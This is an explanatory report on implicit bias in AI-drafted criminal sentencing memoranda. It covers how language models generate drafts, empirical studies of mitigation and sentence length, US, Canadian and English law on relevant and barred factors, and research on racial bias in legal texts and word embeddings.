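# Implicit bias in AI-drafted sentencing arguments, and how to test for it

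## Sentencing arguments and how language models draft them

A sentencing memorandum is a written argument to a judge about what sentence to impose on a person convicted of a crime. Either the prosecution or the defence may file one, and often both do. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, lawyers have been able to ask a large language model for a first draft. These models are programs that generate text from patterns learned from a very large body of earlier text.

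Two defendants with comparable offences and comparable lives might get drafts that differ in tone, length or choice of facts because one of them has a name, a dialect or an address that the training text associates with a particular group. Implicit bias here means a systematic difference of this kind that is linked to a person's group and arises without open hostility or any instruction to discriminate. The term implies nothing about a model's mind. Not every difference is unfair, because the law determines when a person's identity may count at sentencing. Most of what researchers know about sentencing memoranda comes from US federal courts, and the process there shows where a draft can affect the outcome.

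### From conviction to sentence

*Equality in Sentencing Mitigation* (2025), an empirical study by Meixner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, opens with the case of Brent Richards. On 8 January 2018, Richards walked into a bank in Pittsburgh holding what looked like a handgun and left with more than $10,000. He pleaded guilty to bank robbery.

After a conviction, a probation officer investigates the defendant, interviews him with his lawyer present, and writes a presentence report. The report covers the defendant's history and gives a sentencing range, in months, under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which use a grid of offence seriousness and criminal record. Richards's range was 84 to 105 months.

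Both sides can then file sentencing memoranda. Federal rules make these optional, though many judges require them, and no rule specifies what they must contain. In Richards's case, the prosecutor asked for a sentence within the range. The public defender wrote that Richards had been beaten as a boy, had hidden under a bed while relatives smoked crack a few feet away, and had helped his mother unload shoplifted goods from the family car. The defense memorandum drew on interviews with his family and a specialist's written evaluation of his addiction. Both sides can argue the same points aloud at the hearing that normally follows.

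Judges have had wide discretion since the Supreme Court made the Guidelines range advisory in *United States v. Booker* in 2005. A judge must consult the range but may go below it after weighing the offence and the defendant's history and character. Statutory maximums and mandatory minimums still bind. For most of their existence, the Guidelines discouraged judges from giving much weight to things like family ties or a neglected youth. The Sentencing Commission removed that guidance in 2025, so the broader language of the federal sentencing statute now governs. Richards got 54 months, less than 60 per cent of the midpoint of his range.

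Mitigation means the facts a lawyer offers as reasons for a lighter sentence, and Meixner divides it into two kinds. Offence mitigation concerns the crime. For example, a lawyer could argue that Richards's robbery was less serious because his handgun turned out to be a BB gun. Personal mitigation concerns the defendant's life and character, such as the beatings, the addiction and the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. A drafter working from the same documents can give nearly all the space to either kind.

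### How a model produces a draft

A language model drafts a sentencing argument by extending a text that begins with the lawyer's request and the case file (the facts and documents supplied for that case). It adds one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Parity in Practice* (Clark, 2026), a white paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling Congress that the models respond by "predicting the next likely word" and then do the same for each word after it.

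Suppose a draft has reached the words "Mr Richards's childhood was". The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which might be 40 per cent for "marked", 25 per cent for "unstable", 10 per cent for "difficult" and tiny shares for thousands of others. The software usually draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then calculates new probabilities from the longer text. "Marked" leads easily to "by violence" and then to a paragraph about the violence, while "difficult" may simply end the sentence. The same prompt can therefore produce two memoranda that stress different facts. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen, and lowering it makes repeated drafts more alike, though not always identical.

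The probabilities come from training. Developers first fit a model to a very large amount of text, then train it further on sample answers and ratings so that it carries out a request instead of extending it. After that, the lawyer controls the draft mostly through the prompt. An instruction to write eight pages for the defence, addressed to a federal judge, makes the vocabulary and structure of defence advocacy more probable. It may not fully remove a prosecution default, which is a tendency to favour punishment whoever the defendant is.

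Lawyers can also paste in an old memorandum as an example. The draft will tend to copy its headings, tone and proportions. If the example gives a page to the offence and two lines to the defendant's childhood, the new draft may well do the same. Lawyers worked from old documents long before language models, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which reports an experiment on AI-drafted memoranda, describes the reuse of templates as central to legal practice.

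With retrieval, software searches a collection, such as a case-law database or an office's own briefs, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt before the model starts to write. The prompt then contains real authorities and facts, but the model still generates the sentences around them and can misstate the source. Clark cites tests at Stanford in which earlier versions of two legal research products with retrieval gave incorrect information more than 17 per cent of the time, and a third product did so more than 34 per cent of the time. Those products have changed since, but the method still has this weakness.

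### Documented uses in 2025 and 2026

Vendors have been quick to mention sentencing. *AI Criminal Case Document Drafting* (Khan, 2026), a guide on the website of the software company Vidizmo, lists sentencing memoranda among the documents that prosecutors must produce from overflowing case files. The guide is marketing, so it shows what the company hopes to sell. Clark's white paper is professional guidance and doesn't promote a product. It says drafting tools can produce a first version of a sentencing memorandum by gathering the facts, identifying mitigating circumstances and finding precedent, and it encourages defenders to adopt them cautiously.

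Most evidence of how lawyers use language models concerns tasks close to drafting sentencing arguments. The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), an entry in an Oxford atlas of AI in criminal justice, reports that prosecutors and defence lawyers have begun to use general chatbots and legal research products to summarise precedents and draft motions. The public defender's office in Miami-Dade County, Florida, gave 100 attorneys access to CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant from Thomson Reuters. The atlas's closest example to sentencing is SentencingStats, which some federal defenders use to support their arguments. It produces statistical reports on past sentences, so a lawyer or another tool still has to write the memorandum.

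In the most detailed example, New Jersey's public defenders use a state-built tool for first drafts of letters, policies and informational memos, but not for legal briefs, according to Clark. The office also worked with Princeton University on a library of its past work. *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes the current version, which searches thousands of appellate briefs and hundreds of internal documents for those most relevant to an attorney's question. The attorney still does the writing. This fits the views of the 17 defence practitioners interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), who considered defence strategy and courtroom representation the work least suited to AI because both depend on judgement about context and on human relationships.

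The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes a Texas district attorney who uses AI to summarise handwritten documents, translate Spanish and sift social media data. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* reports that prosecutors, police and court officials increasingly use consumer chatbots for charging documents and case summaries.

Other uses came to light because they went wrong. Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, admitted that improper use of AI had led to errors in four criminal cases, Government Technology reported. Georgia's Supreme Court disciplined a prosecutor over fake and misleading citations, according to the National Law Review's *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools* (2026). In New Mexico, a defence lawyer appealing a murder conviction filed a brief with police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to KSL's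 *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that two federal judges acknowledged in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to draft court orders containing factual errors.

None of these accounts identifies a filed sentencing memorandum that a model drafted, though such memoranda may well exist. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, but a court would see no error in a competent draft that says a little less about one defendant's childhood than about another's. By Clark's count, nearly two dozen jurisdictions now require lawyers to disclose AI assistance or verify its output, but the requirements vary widely.

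### Why the wording matters

Meixner's study of memoranda filed by lawyers offers the best available evidence of how much a thinner draft could harm a defendant. He drew a sample of 302 federal felony cases from 2015 to 2018, weighted by the size of each district, and left out cases in which the judge had little room to respond to mitigation, such as those with an agreed sentence. He then counted the words that each defence memorandum gave to each of thirteen kinds of argument, usually assigning a whole paragraph to one kind. A second coder independently coded fifteen test cases, and the two agreed closely. Meixner added 64 cases to compare individual attorneys, bringing the total to more than 350 memoranda.

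Meixner measured each sentence as a percentage of the midpoint of the defendant's Guidelines range. He used regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding others fixed, to control for the type of crime, criminal record, age, gender and whether the defendant was in custody before sentencing. Each additional 1,000 words of personal mitigation was associated with a sentence about 13 percentage points lower on that scale. The average midpoint was about 120 months, so the difference is about 16 months. Given the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 8 to 18 points. Offence mitigation had no clear association with the sentence.

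The finer categories varied widely:

| Argument in the memorandum | Type | Change in sentence per 1,000 more words (points) | Clear at the 5 per cent level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence less serious than it appears | Offence | +2.5 | No |
| Defendant less culpable than others | Offence | −7.7 | No |
| Harm to victims was small | Offence | +15.6 | Yes |
| Harm to victims acknowledged | Offence | +23.0 | No |
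| Remorse, with supporting evidence | Offence | +7.4 | No |
| Remorse, without evidence | Offence | +53.9 | Yes |
| Past trauma | Personal | −9.9 | No |
| Good character | Personal | −11.7 | Yes |
| General family background | Personal | −5.2 | No |
| Collateral consequences, such as a family losing its carer | Personal | −41.3 | Yes |
| Health, with supporting evidence | Personal | −17.5 | Yes |
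| Health, without evidence | Personal | +6.8 | No |
| Age | Personal | +12.0 | No |

Some of these figures are based on little text. Nearly 90 per cent of the memoranda contained no argument that minimised the victims' harm, and Meixner treats that result with caution. Still, a tool that fills a page with unsupported claims of remorse may not help the defendant.

Meixner found no clear evidence that race changes how much mitigation helps a defendant. An extra 1,000 words of personal mitigation was associated with sentences 12.4 points lower for White defendants and 14.8 points lower for Black and Hispanic defendants, whom he grouped together because the sample was small. The gap could easily be due to chance, but the two groups had only 127 and 159 people, and his standard errors are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 7 points in favour of White defendants to about 12 points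 in favour of Black and Hispanic defendants. Even if mitigation helped both groups equally, their sentences could still differ. With the amount of mitigation held constant, Hispanic defendants received sentences about 17 points higher than White defendants, and Black defendants about 8 points higher, though the second figure is less certain.

Attorneys wrote about 2,100 words of mitigation for White defendants and 1,650 for Black and Hispanic defendants. Most of that gap seems to come from pretrial detention, which makes it harder for a defendant to work with a lawyer and collect records. Custody rates were 55 per cent for White defendants, 77 per cent for Black defendants and 78 per cent for Hispanic defendants. Once Meixner controlled for custody and the other case characteristics, race no longer predicted the total amount of mitigation. It still predicted the length of health arguments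 backed by evidence, which averaged 286 words in White defendants' memoranda and 136 in those of Black and Hispanic defendants. Unequal access to medical care, and so to medical records, may be part of the reason.

The amount of personal mitigation also depended heavily on the lawyer. Private attorneys whom the court appoints when the public defender cannot act averaged 639 words of it, compared with 1,042 for federal defenders and 1,167 for attorneys whom defendants hired. To see whether individual habits matter, Meixner picked four federal defenders who had written a great deal of personal mitigation in one case and four who had written little, then read eight more of each lawyer's cases. In those cases, the first four wrote nearly five times as much personal mitigation as the other four, but about the same amount of offence mitigation.

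These findings do not show that writing more in itself earns a defendant leniency. A defendant with a long, documented illness gives the lawyer more to write about and the judge a stronger reason for leniency, and the judge would have learned of the illness from the presentence report anyway. The consistency of the eight defenders suggests that long memoranda reflect more than unusually sympathetic clients, but a lawyer who writes at length may also investigate harder and speak better at the hearing. The study did not measure employment or social class. Meixner himself says that more mitigation is not necessarily better.

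Some experimental evidence suggests that mitigating facts influence judges. In a survey that Meixner describes, Tina Freiburger gave just under 200 judges short descriptions of crimes, and they generally chose lower sentences when the defendant had children to care for. This supports including such facts, but is little evidence that writing more about them helps. The memoranda in Meixner's main sample also date from before ChatGPT, when writing a thousand words about a client's life usually took hours of interviews and record requests. A model can produce the same amount of text in seconds from a thin case file, and nobody has shown that judges respond to it in the same way. The most important thing to check in an AI draft is whether it omits a documented illness or a dependent child that the same tool would have mentioned for another defendant.

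## When a difference between two drafts is prejudicial

A prejudicial completion is generated text that treats a person worse on a ground that neither the law nor the task gives any reason to use. If a drafting tool mentions one defendant's documented illness and leaves out another's, the second defendant has a fair complaint in any country. Other differences are harder to judge. If the draft for a Black defendant discusses racial profiling by the police and the draft for a White defendant does not, a tester has to decide whether that is a fault in the tool or good lawyering. Testers need some legal knowledge to apply the definition, because courts in different places accept different grounds, and prosecutors and defence lawyers have different duties.

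### Relevant, barred and contested facts

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) lets federal judges consider "any information concerning the background, character and conduct of the defendant" unless another law prohibits it. The defendant's role in the crime, criminal record, health and childhood are all clearly relevant, as is the harm to victims, and a drafting tool should treat these factors the same way for every defendant.

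Race is the clearest barred ground, even though the U.S. Sentencing Commission has deleted its most explicit statement on the subject. Until November 2025, under a policy statement in the Guidelines, race, sex, national origin, creed, religion and socio-economic status were "not relevant in the determination of a sentence". The Commission's *Simplification Summary Chart* (2025) lists that statement among the removed provisions. A language model trained on older briefs may still cite it as current law. The remaining text requires neutrality on race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status only in calculating the Guidelines range, and the commentary adds that the limits Congress placed on the Commission do not apply to the sentencing judge.

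The U.S. Sentencing Commission's deletions from the Guidelines don't allow a judge to sentence by race. The Commission intended them to be outcome neutral, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds judges whatever the Guidelines contain. In *United States v. Kaba* (2007), a federal appeals court set aside a heroin sentence because the judge had suggested that a long term would send a message to people from the defendant's home country, Guinea. According to Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, the seven amendments due to take effect on 1 November 2026 concern other matters, such as drug offences and cases with multiple counts.

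Poverty is more contested. The Constitution protects poor defendants less strongly than racial groups, so the deleted sentence was the clearest obstacle to arguing that poverty helps explain a crime. The Commission also deleted a statement that a disadvantaged upbringing was not a relevant ground for departing from the range. Defence lawyers can now make both arguments without a policy statement against them, but judges have little guidance on how much weight to give either. *Did the Sentencing Commission Just Make the Guidelines Even Worse?* criticises the change for this reason and warns of greater unwarranted disparity.

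Immigration status can be lawfully relevant in one argument and prejudicial in another. Under the First Step Act, a 2018 federal law, prisoners who are willing to join certain programmes can earn up to 15 days off for every 30 they serve. As *Sentencing Immigrants* (2026) explains, deportable immigrants cannot get this reduction. Leaving aside other credits, a citizen with a 60-month sentence could leave after about 40 months, while a deportable prisoner would serve the full term. A defence lawyer therefore has good reason to mention a client's immigration status, but a prosecutor has no good reason to use it to make the client sound dangerous.

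Some relevant facts are also proxies, because they help a reader or model infer a protected trait. A steady job is a lawful mitigating factor, but employment rates differ between racial groups. A tester should therefore check whether the tool gives the same job history the same weight for each defendant, rather than whether it ignores employment.

### Why identical drafts can be the wrong goal

Canadian law requires judges to consider some differences in background. Section 718.2(e) of the Criminal Code directs them to consider alternatives to prison for all offenders, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". In *R v Gladue* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted this as a duty to consider the systemic or background factors that helped bring an Indigenous person before the court, and the kinds of sanction that might suit that person's heritage. In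 *R v Ipeelee* (2012), it added that the offender need not prove that those factors caused the crime. The Court denied that this automatically reduces sentences because of race, and it left Jamie Gladue's three-year sentence for manslaughter in place.

For Black defendants, the leading case is *R v Morris* (2021), from Ontario's Court of Appeal. Kevin Morris had carried a loaded handgun. The court held that evidence of anti-Black racism could reduce a defendant's moral responsibility but could not make the offence less serious. It required some connection between the racism and the circumstances said to explain the crime, but not strict proof of causation. It declined to extend the statutory rule for Indigenous offenders to Black offenders, and it found the trial judge's sentence too low. A Canadian tool that wrote the same memorandum for an Indigenous client as for everyone else would leave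 out arguments the judge has a duty to consider.

A related question caused a bitter dispute in England and Wales in 2025. The Sentencing Council, an independent body that writes guidelines for judges, planned to tell courts that a presentence report would normally be necessary for defendants in certain groups, including women, young adults, pregnant defendants and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

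The Council's chairman, Lord Justice William Davis, defended the guideline by saying that a report informs the judge but does not decide the sentence. Courts could still order one for a defendant outside the list. Supporters also pointed to official figures showing that some minority groups received harsher sentences, a disparity that better information might help correct. Robert Jenrick, the Conservative justice spokesman, called the plan "two-tier" justice. The Labour Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, accepted that disparities existed but objected to making access to a report depend on ethnicity or faith, and thought ministers and Parliament should decide how to respond. The critics also had a practical point, because a report can persuade a judge to choose a community sentence over prison and so may be an advantage to the person who gets one.

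The Council suspended the guideline just before it was due to start on 1 April, and in June Parliament passed a law barring guidelines on presentence reports from referring to personal characteristics such as race or religion. Judges can still order a report whenever they need one, and defence lawyers can still describe what a particular client has lived through. The two sides disagreed about whether fairness means applying the same rule to everyone or giving everyone the same chance of having the judge learn the relevant facts, and anyone who tests a drafting tool has to make a similar choice.

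### Three standards for one pair of drafts

Suppose a defence lawyer runs a case file through a tool twice, changing only the man's race from White to Black. The man is 24, has no criminal record, and carried a loaded pistol. He has post-traumatic stress disorder, and the police stopped and searched him eleven times before he turned 18 and found nothing. The file includes a city report showing that officers stopped Black teenagers far more often than White ones. Suppose also that judges in this court give the Black man a somewhat longer sentence when the papers are identical.

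Under a same-text standard, the two drafts should match except for the stated race. Because repeated drafts from the same file vary, in practice the tester checks whether drafts from the two versions of the file differ more from each other than drafts from the same version do. This test requires almost no legal judgement, although some philosophers doubt that anyone can change a person's race and hold the rest of his life fixed.

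Equal quality of advocacy means that each draft makes the lawful arguments its file supports, with the same skill and prominence. Equal expected outcome means that the two drafts would lead, on average, to the same sentence.

| What the tool writes | Same text | Equal quality of advocacy | Equal expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical drafts that mention the stops but not the city report | Pass | Fail: the Black client loses an argument his file supports | Fail: he still gets the longer sentence |
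| The same drafts, plus a paragraph for the Black client that links the stops to the report | Fail | Pass | Depends on how judges respond to the paragraph |
| Identical drafts, except that the White client's leaves out his stress disorder | Fail | Fail | May pass, because both men now get long sentences |

The last row shows that judging drafts by outcome alone can miss a tool that makes sentences equal by serving one client badly. Aiming for equal sentences could also force a tool to pad or invent mitigation when the case file is thin. Suppose that the link Meixner found, of about 13 points per 1,000 words of personal mitigation, were causal, which his data cannot establish. If judges in this court gave the Black man a sentence 8 points higher, to pick a figure for illustration, his draft would need about 600 extra words to cancel the gap.

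Equal quality can also be judged across real cases with different facts. Alongside Brent Richards, the bank robber with the detailed memorandum, Meixner describes Torrence Triplett, a Black man who sold small amounts of cocaine in Denver. Triplett had joined a gang as a child, become addicted to drugs and lost his mother to cancer. His court-appointed lawyer summarised this briefly and spent more of the memorandum arguing that a long sentence would not benefit society. Triplett got 41 months, the top of his range. We can't know whether a fuller memorandum would have helped, but the lawyer visibly left material unused. Checking whether the two memoranda had the same text would be useless, because memoranda about people with different lives should differ.

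For defence drafts, equal quality is the best main standard because it measures something the lawyer controls and leaves room for arguments like those in *Morris*. Applying it requires someone with legal knowledge to judge which arguments a file supports, and two lawyers may disagree. The same-text standard works well as an easy way to flag possible bias when nothing in the file makes race legally relevant. Expected outcome matters most to the defendant, but it depends on judges as well as on the draft.

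### What prosecutors and defence lawyers owe

A US prosecutor represents the public. The Supreme Court said in *Berger v. United States* (1935) that the public's interest is "not that it shall win a case, but that justice shall be done". Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the prosecution must also disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. Prosecutors may still argue hard for a long sentence, and they need not write the defence's mitigation section. A prosecution draft that says little about childhood trauma is therefore prejudicial if the tool is brief only for Black defendants, but not if it is equally brief for everyone.

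A defence lawyer owes loyalty to one client. The lawyer must not lie to the court but has no duty to argue for a harsher sentence, so a draft that gives equal space to both sides may fail the client. A defence tool that favours the prosecution by default has a serious defect, even if it treats every group the same.

A defense lawyer's loyalty to her client can conflict with avoiding bias when a stereotype would help the client. A model might write that a defendant is harmless because mothers are naturally gentle, or because her immigrant community respects the law. The lawyer could reasonably defend using such an argument because her job is to get the client home. No general US rule settles whether she may file it. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 8.4(g) forbids discriminatory conduct by lawyers but exempts "legitimate advice or advocacy", and many states have not adopted it.

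There are still good reasons to delete the sentence from the draft. In *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992), the Supreme Court barred defence lawyers from striking jurors because of race, so loyalty to a client does not excuse every use of race. Judges cannot lawfully reduce a defendant's sentence because of sex or ethnicity as such, which makes the argument weak as well as distasteful. Racial generalisations can also harm the client. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), Duane Buck's own lawyer in Texas had called a psychologist who linked Buck's race to a higher risk of violence, and the Supreme Court held that no competent defence attorney would introduce such evidence.

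A better draft would state that this mother takes her son to dialysis three times a week. That is a fact about her, just as the police stops were facts about the man with the pistol. The stereotype is instead a claim about what members of a group are like. Testers should flag such stereotypes even when they favour the defendant.

### *McCleskey* and the Racial Justice Act

A defendant's options for contesting a prejudicial draft depend heavily on where the case is. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a White police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases, in which David Baldus and colleagues found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White, after controlling for 39 other factors. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against him five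 to four. The ruling requires a defendant to prove that the decision-makers in his own case acted with discriminatory purpose, as the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code recounts in *California's Racial Justice Act and Related Matters* (2025).

Under that rule, a paired test showing that a prosecutor's tool writes harsher memoranda about Black defendants would rarely be enough to prove purpose. The prosecutor may not have noticed the pattern, and even knowing about it might not be enough, because the Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that purpose means acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A filing that openly argued from race would be easier to challenge because its own words would be the evidence.

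California rejected *McCleskey* in its Racial Justice Act of 2020. The current text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1071* (2025) reproduces, requires the defendant to show by a preponderance of the evidence that a violation occurred, meaning more likely than not, but does not require proof of intent. The Act covers biased conduct and language, as well as racial disparities in charges, convictions and sentences.

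Language is discriminatory if, to an objective observer, it appeals to racial bias "explicitly or implicitly". This includes coded words and comparisons with animals, but not quoting someone else's relevant words or giving a neutral physical description of a suspect. The rule applies to "an attorney in the case", so a lawyer on either side who files an AI draft would presumably be responsible for its wording. The language provision refers to words used in court during the trial, so one could argue that it does not cover a written memorandum, but the separate provision on exhibiting bias has no such limit.

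Courts and legislators have disagreed about coded words. The Committee on Revision of the Penal Code describes an appeal court that found a violation where a prosecutor had linked a defendant's skin tone and "ethnic presentation" to deception. Other courts found no violation where a prosecutor called a defendant a "monster" or "predator" while describing cruel acts, or where a judge referred to "the gangster life". When legislators amended the Act in October 2025, they criticised courts for overlooking words such as "predator", "monster" and "thug", and gratuitous references to gangs, tattoos or neighbourhoods. A tester can choose search terms from their list, but not every use of those words is a violation.

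The California Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in June 2026. One of its decisions, *People v. Bankston* (2026), written by Justice Kruger, reversed the death sentence of a Black man whom a prosecutor had compared to a Bengal tiger. Both sides had agreed that the sentence should not stand, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. The Death Penalty Information Center's *California Racial Justice Act Results in Death Sentence Reversal for Black Man* reports that defendants of Asian and Mexican heritage did not win relief over the same metaphor. A tool that compared every defendant to a tiger would pass a same-text test and could still break the law in some cases.

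The California Courts Newsroom's *California's Racial Justice Act Goes to Court* (2026) reports that two justices thought the rulings narrowed the Act by making violations harder to establish and leaving "harmless" ones without a remedy. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation's *California Supreme Court Rejects Automatic Reversal in Racial Justice Act Cases* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that parts of the Act could undo valid convictions for serious violence. The Act's text excuses harmless violations only where the court entered judgment before 2021, so that exception would not cover a memorandum drafted today.

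To win a statistical claim, a defendant must show that he received a longer sentence than similarly situated people convicted of the same offence, and that courts in the county more often impose longer sentences for that offence on people of his race. The difference must be significant, though not necessarily statistically significant, and the prosecution can offer race-neutral reasons for it. By July 2025, the Committee on Revision of the Penal Code knew of only three trial-court rulings on the merits of statistical claims. Defendants lost two. In the third, from Contra Costa County, an expert testified that Black people were almost 44 per cent more likely to face a more serious gang charge, and the judge dismissed that charge.

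Lawyers can also use AI to make these claims. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a platform that uses ordinary statistical code to compare California prison sentences and a language model to write up the results. Human graders gave 30 of these reports an average of about 0.8 out of 1 for explaining the uncertainty of the main estimates, but only 0.61 for explaining the limits of the sample. The prompt tells the model to attribute disparities to systemic factors, so a lawyer should not mistake that attribution for a finding from the data.

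A paired test of a prosecutor's drafting tool would not prove a statistical violation by itself, because it measures differences between drafts, and a statistical violation concerns actual charges, convictions and sentences. The test could still weaken the prosecution's race-neutral explanation for a gap in those outcomes. It might also help with a language claim, since evidence that certain words appear disproportionately in cases against one racial group is relevant under the Act. Defendants who show good cause can ask for relevant evidence in the state's possession, which could include prosecutors' prompts, saved drafts and test results unless a privilege protects them.

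## How prejudice in legal records can reach a new draft

A sentencing draft draws on many earlier documents. Judges and lawyers write about past cases, courts and publishers release some of that writing, and developers train a model on it along with much other text. They then adjust the model using human ratings. Finally, a lawyer adds precedents, an office template and the case file. Prejudice could enter or drop out at any of these steps. Researchers have studied several steps separately, but nobody appears to have traced a particular prejudice from an old court record to a new sentencing memorandum.

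### Bias in past sentences

Some of the best evidence of bias in past sentencing concerns first names. In *Does “Jamal” Receive a Harsher Sentence Than “James”?*, Kenthirarajah, Camp and colleagues (2023) studied a random sample of 296 Black men in Florida prisons who were sentenced between 1998 and 2006, at ages 18 to 24. White online raters scored how stereotypically Black or White each first name seemed. After controlling for criminal record, offence severity and other factors, the researchers found that men with more stereotypically Black names had received longer sentences. The difference was 409 days between names one standard deviation above the average score and names one below it. The plausible range runs from just above zero to nearly twice that estimate, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

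Prison records can't prove that the names caused the difference, because men with different names may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Kenthirarajah and colleagues therefore ran an experiment, randomly attaching names to real case records of Black defendants. Participants again recommended longer sentences for defendants with more stereotypically Black names. Public Health Post's *Jamal vs James* reports that these participants were ordinary Americans recruited online, so the experiment did not test judges directly.

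In *Does Racial Bias Explain the Black-White Sentencing Gap across U.S. Courts?*, Light and Vachuska (2024) compared places instead of names. If local prejudice drives sentencing, the gap between Black and White defendants should be wider in federal districts where racial bias is more common. They found no evidence of this for either implicit or explicit bias, and data from county courts gave the same result. Both studies could be right, because a comparison between districts would miss any bias that is equally common everywhere, and judges may not share the attitudes of the people around them. Light and Vachuska did find suggestive evidence that prosecutors applied mandatory minimums disproportionately to Black defendants in districts with more explicit racial hostility.

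The race of the judge and prosecutor may also affect the gap between Black and White defendants. In *The Legal Reproduction of Racism*, Chen, Nagarathinam and Reinhart analysed more than 50,000 New Orleans cases from 1988 to 1999. They found that the gap was widest when the judge was White and the prosecutor Black, and narrowest when both were Black. They put these gaps at about 13.5 and 3.7 per cent, but the coefficients in their simplest model work out to roughly 57 and 8 per cent, so the sizes are doubtful. They also suggest that White judges were undercutting Black prosecutors, which the data cannot confirm.

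In *A Theoretical and Empirical Critique of Racial Innocence in Sentencing*, Omori and colleagues (2025) argue that race-neutral research presumes "racial innocence" and so helps to deny racial power. One practical version of this concern is that controlling for a defendant's criminal record and charges may remove part of the bias a study is meant to measure, because police and prosecutors help create both.

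Sentences can differ unfairly even when the documents contain no prejudiced words. Suppose a judge gives James 60 months and Jamal 72 months for the same kind of robbery, and explains both sentences with the same paragraph about deterrence. A model trained on decisions like these could learn that one name tends to appear near larger numbers, which might raise the sentence that a prosecution draft requests without changing its tone. If the disparity began with a mandatory-minimum charge, the judge's explanation may cite only the law that required the sentence. Prejudiced words can also stay in the record without having affected the sentence, as when a prosecutor's memorandum calls a defendant a predator and the judge ignores it.

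### Bias in the language of legal texts

To study the words themselves, researchers have used word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, calculated so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. A common test gives each name a score, which is its average similarity to a set of pleasant words minus its average similarity to a set of unpleasant words. The effect size, written *d*, compares two groups of names:

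*d* = (average score of group A − average score of group B) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

It ranges from −2 to 2, and researchers usually treat 0.5 as a medium effect.

Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019), in *Racial bias in legal language*, applied this approach to more than one million US appellate opinions. African-American names were more closely associated with unpleasant words, and European-American names with pleasant ones. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, repeated the work with over 12 million opinions, some dating back to 1650. They found an effect of 0.88 in favour of European-American names, which is large but smaller than the 1.41 found in embeddings that other researchers had trained on general web text. Leaving out older cases did not remove the racial and gender associations.

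Matthews and colleagues also adapted the test to the way courts write. An opinion often gives a person's first name once and uses the surname afterward, so a test of first names misses much of the text. They therefore used surnames that belong overwhelmingly to one racial group in the US census, and added sets of positive and negative legal words. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were closer than European surnames to pleasant words, but also closer to negative legal words. Words for women were slightly more pleasant than words for men, but were closer to "deny", while words for men were closer to "grant" (*d* = 0.46). A check for only insulting or unpleasant language would have missed these patterns.

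It is harder to say how much of this is prejudice. If people with Hispanic surnames lose more motions, those surnames will appear near "denied" even if every judge writes neutrally. The embedding mixes the wording of the opinions with the outcomes they report and the kinds of case that bring people to court. But the associations appear across several areas of law, so one type of case can't explain them all.

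Counting words that refer to race is even less informative. In *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (2023), some models built for legal text used terms for Black people slightly more often than terms for White people when summarising UK judgments. But those judgments may discuss discrimination laws such as the Race Relations Act 1976, and an accurate summary of such a case has to mention race. *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments* (2025) similarly notes that words describing a group are not enough on their own to create bias in a model.

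### Does public text favour the prosecution?

A model can learn only from the records that developers collect. Matthews and colleagues ran into this limit when they looked for 200 surnames for each racial group, each appearing in at least 300 opinions. For Native Americans and Alaskans they found only 46, even after lowering the minimum to 30 opinions, because fewer tribal courts publish their opinions or have them collected by the database.

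In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo propose that a broader form of selection might lead a model to favour punishment whoever the defendant is. Police and prosecutors produce reports, charging documents and press releases, and journalists turn many of these into articles. Defence lawyers often prefer to keep their clients out of the news. Charging documents confidently assert guilt before anyone has proved it. Guilty pleas account for about 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state convictions, so most cases never produce a trial record of the defence contesting the prosecution's account. Tough-on-crime rhetoric has also been prominent in American politics since the 1970s.

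The argument is plausible, but its central claim is an assumption. Pulvino and his co-authors write that prosecution-side material "appears to exceed" defence material, but they don't count either kind. There is also a good deal of public text on the other side. Defendants bring most criminal appeals, so appellate opinions describe many defence arguments, though often to reject them. Law firms, campaigners and academics publish criticism of harsh sentencing. Defence lawyers can also file material after a guilty plea, as Brent Richards's lawyer did with a detailed memorandum.

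Researchers could test the claim in two stages. First, they could sample criminal-justice documents from an open training collection and ask lawyers to label each passage as prosecution, defence, court or neither. Labelling passages would work better than labelling whole documents, because one opinion can contain both sides' arguments. The labels would show the balance of the text, but not how it affects drafts. Second, to test that effect, researchers could further train three identical copies of an open model, one on prosecution writing, one on the same amount of defence writing and one on an equal mixture, and then give all three the same case files. If the mixture of text causes the prosecution default, the copy trained on prosecution writing should favour punishment more than the copy trained on defence writing. If all three copies still favour punishment, the cause may lie in the earlier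 training, the human ratings or the wording of the request.

Even if the claim is true, it would not explain racial bias, because a model trained on too much prosecution writing might produce equally harsh arguments against defendants of every race.

### How a model responds to race when nobody states it

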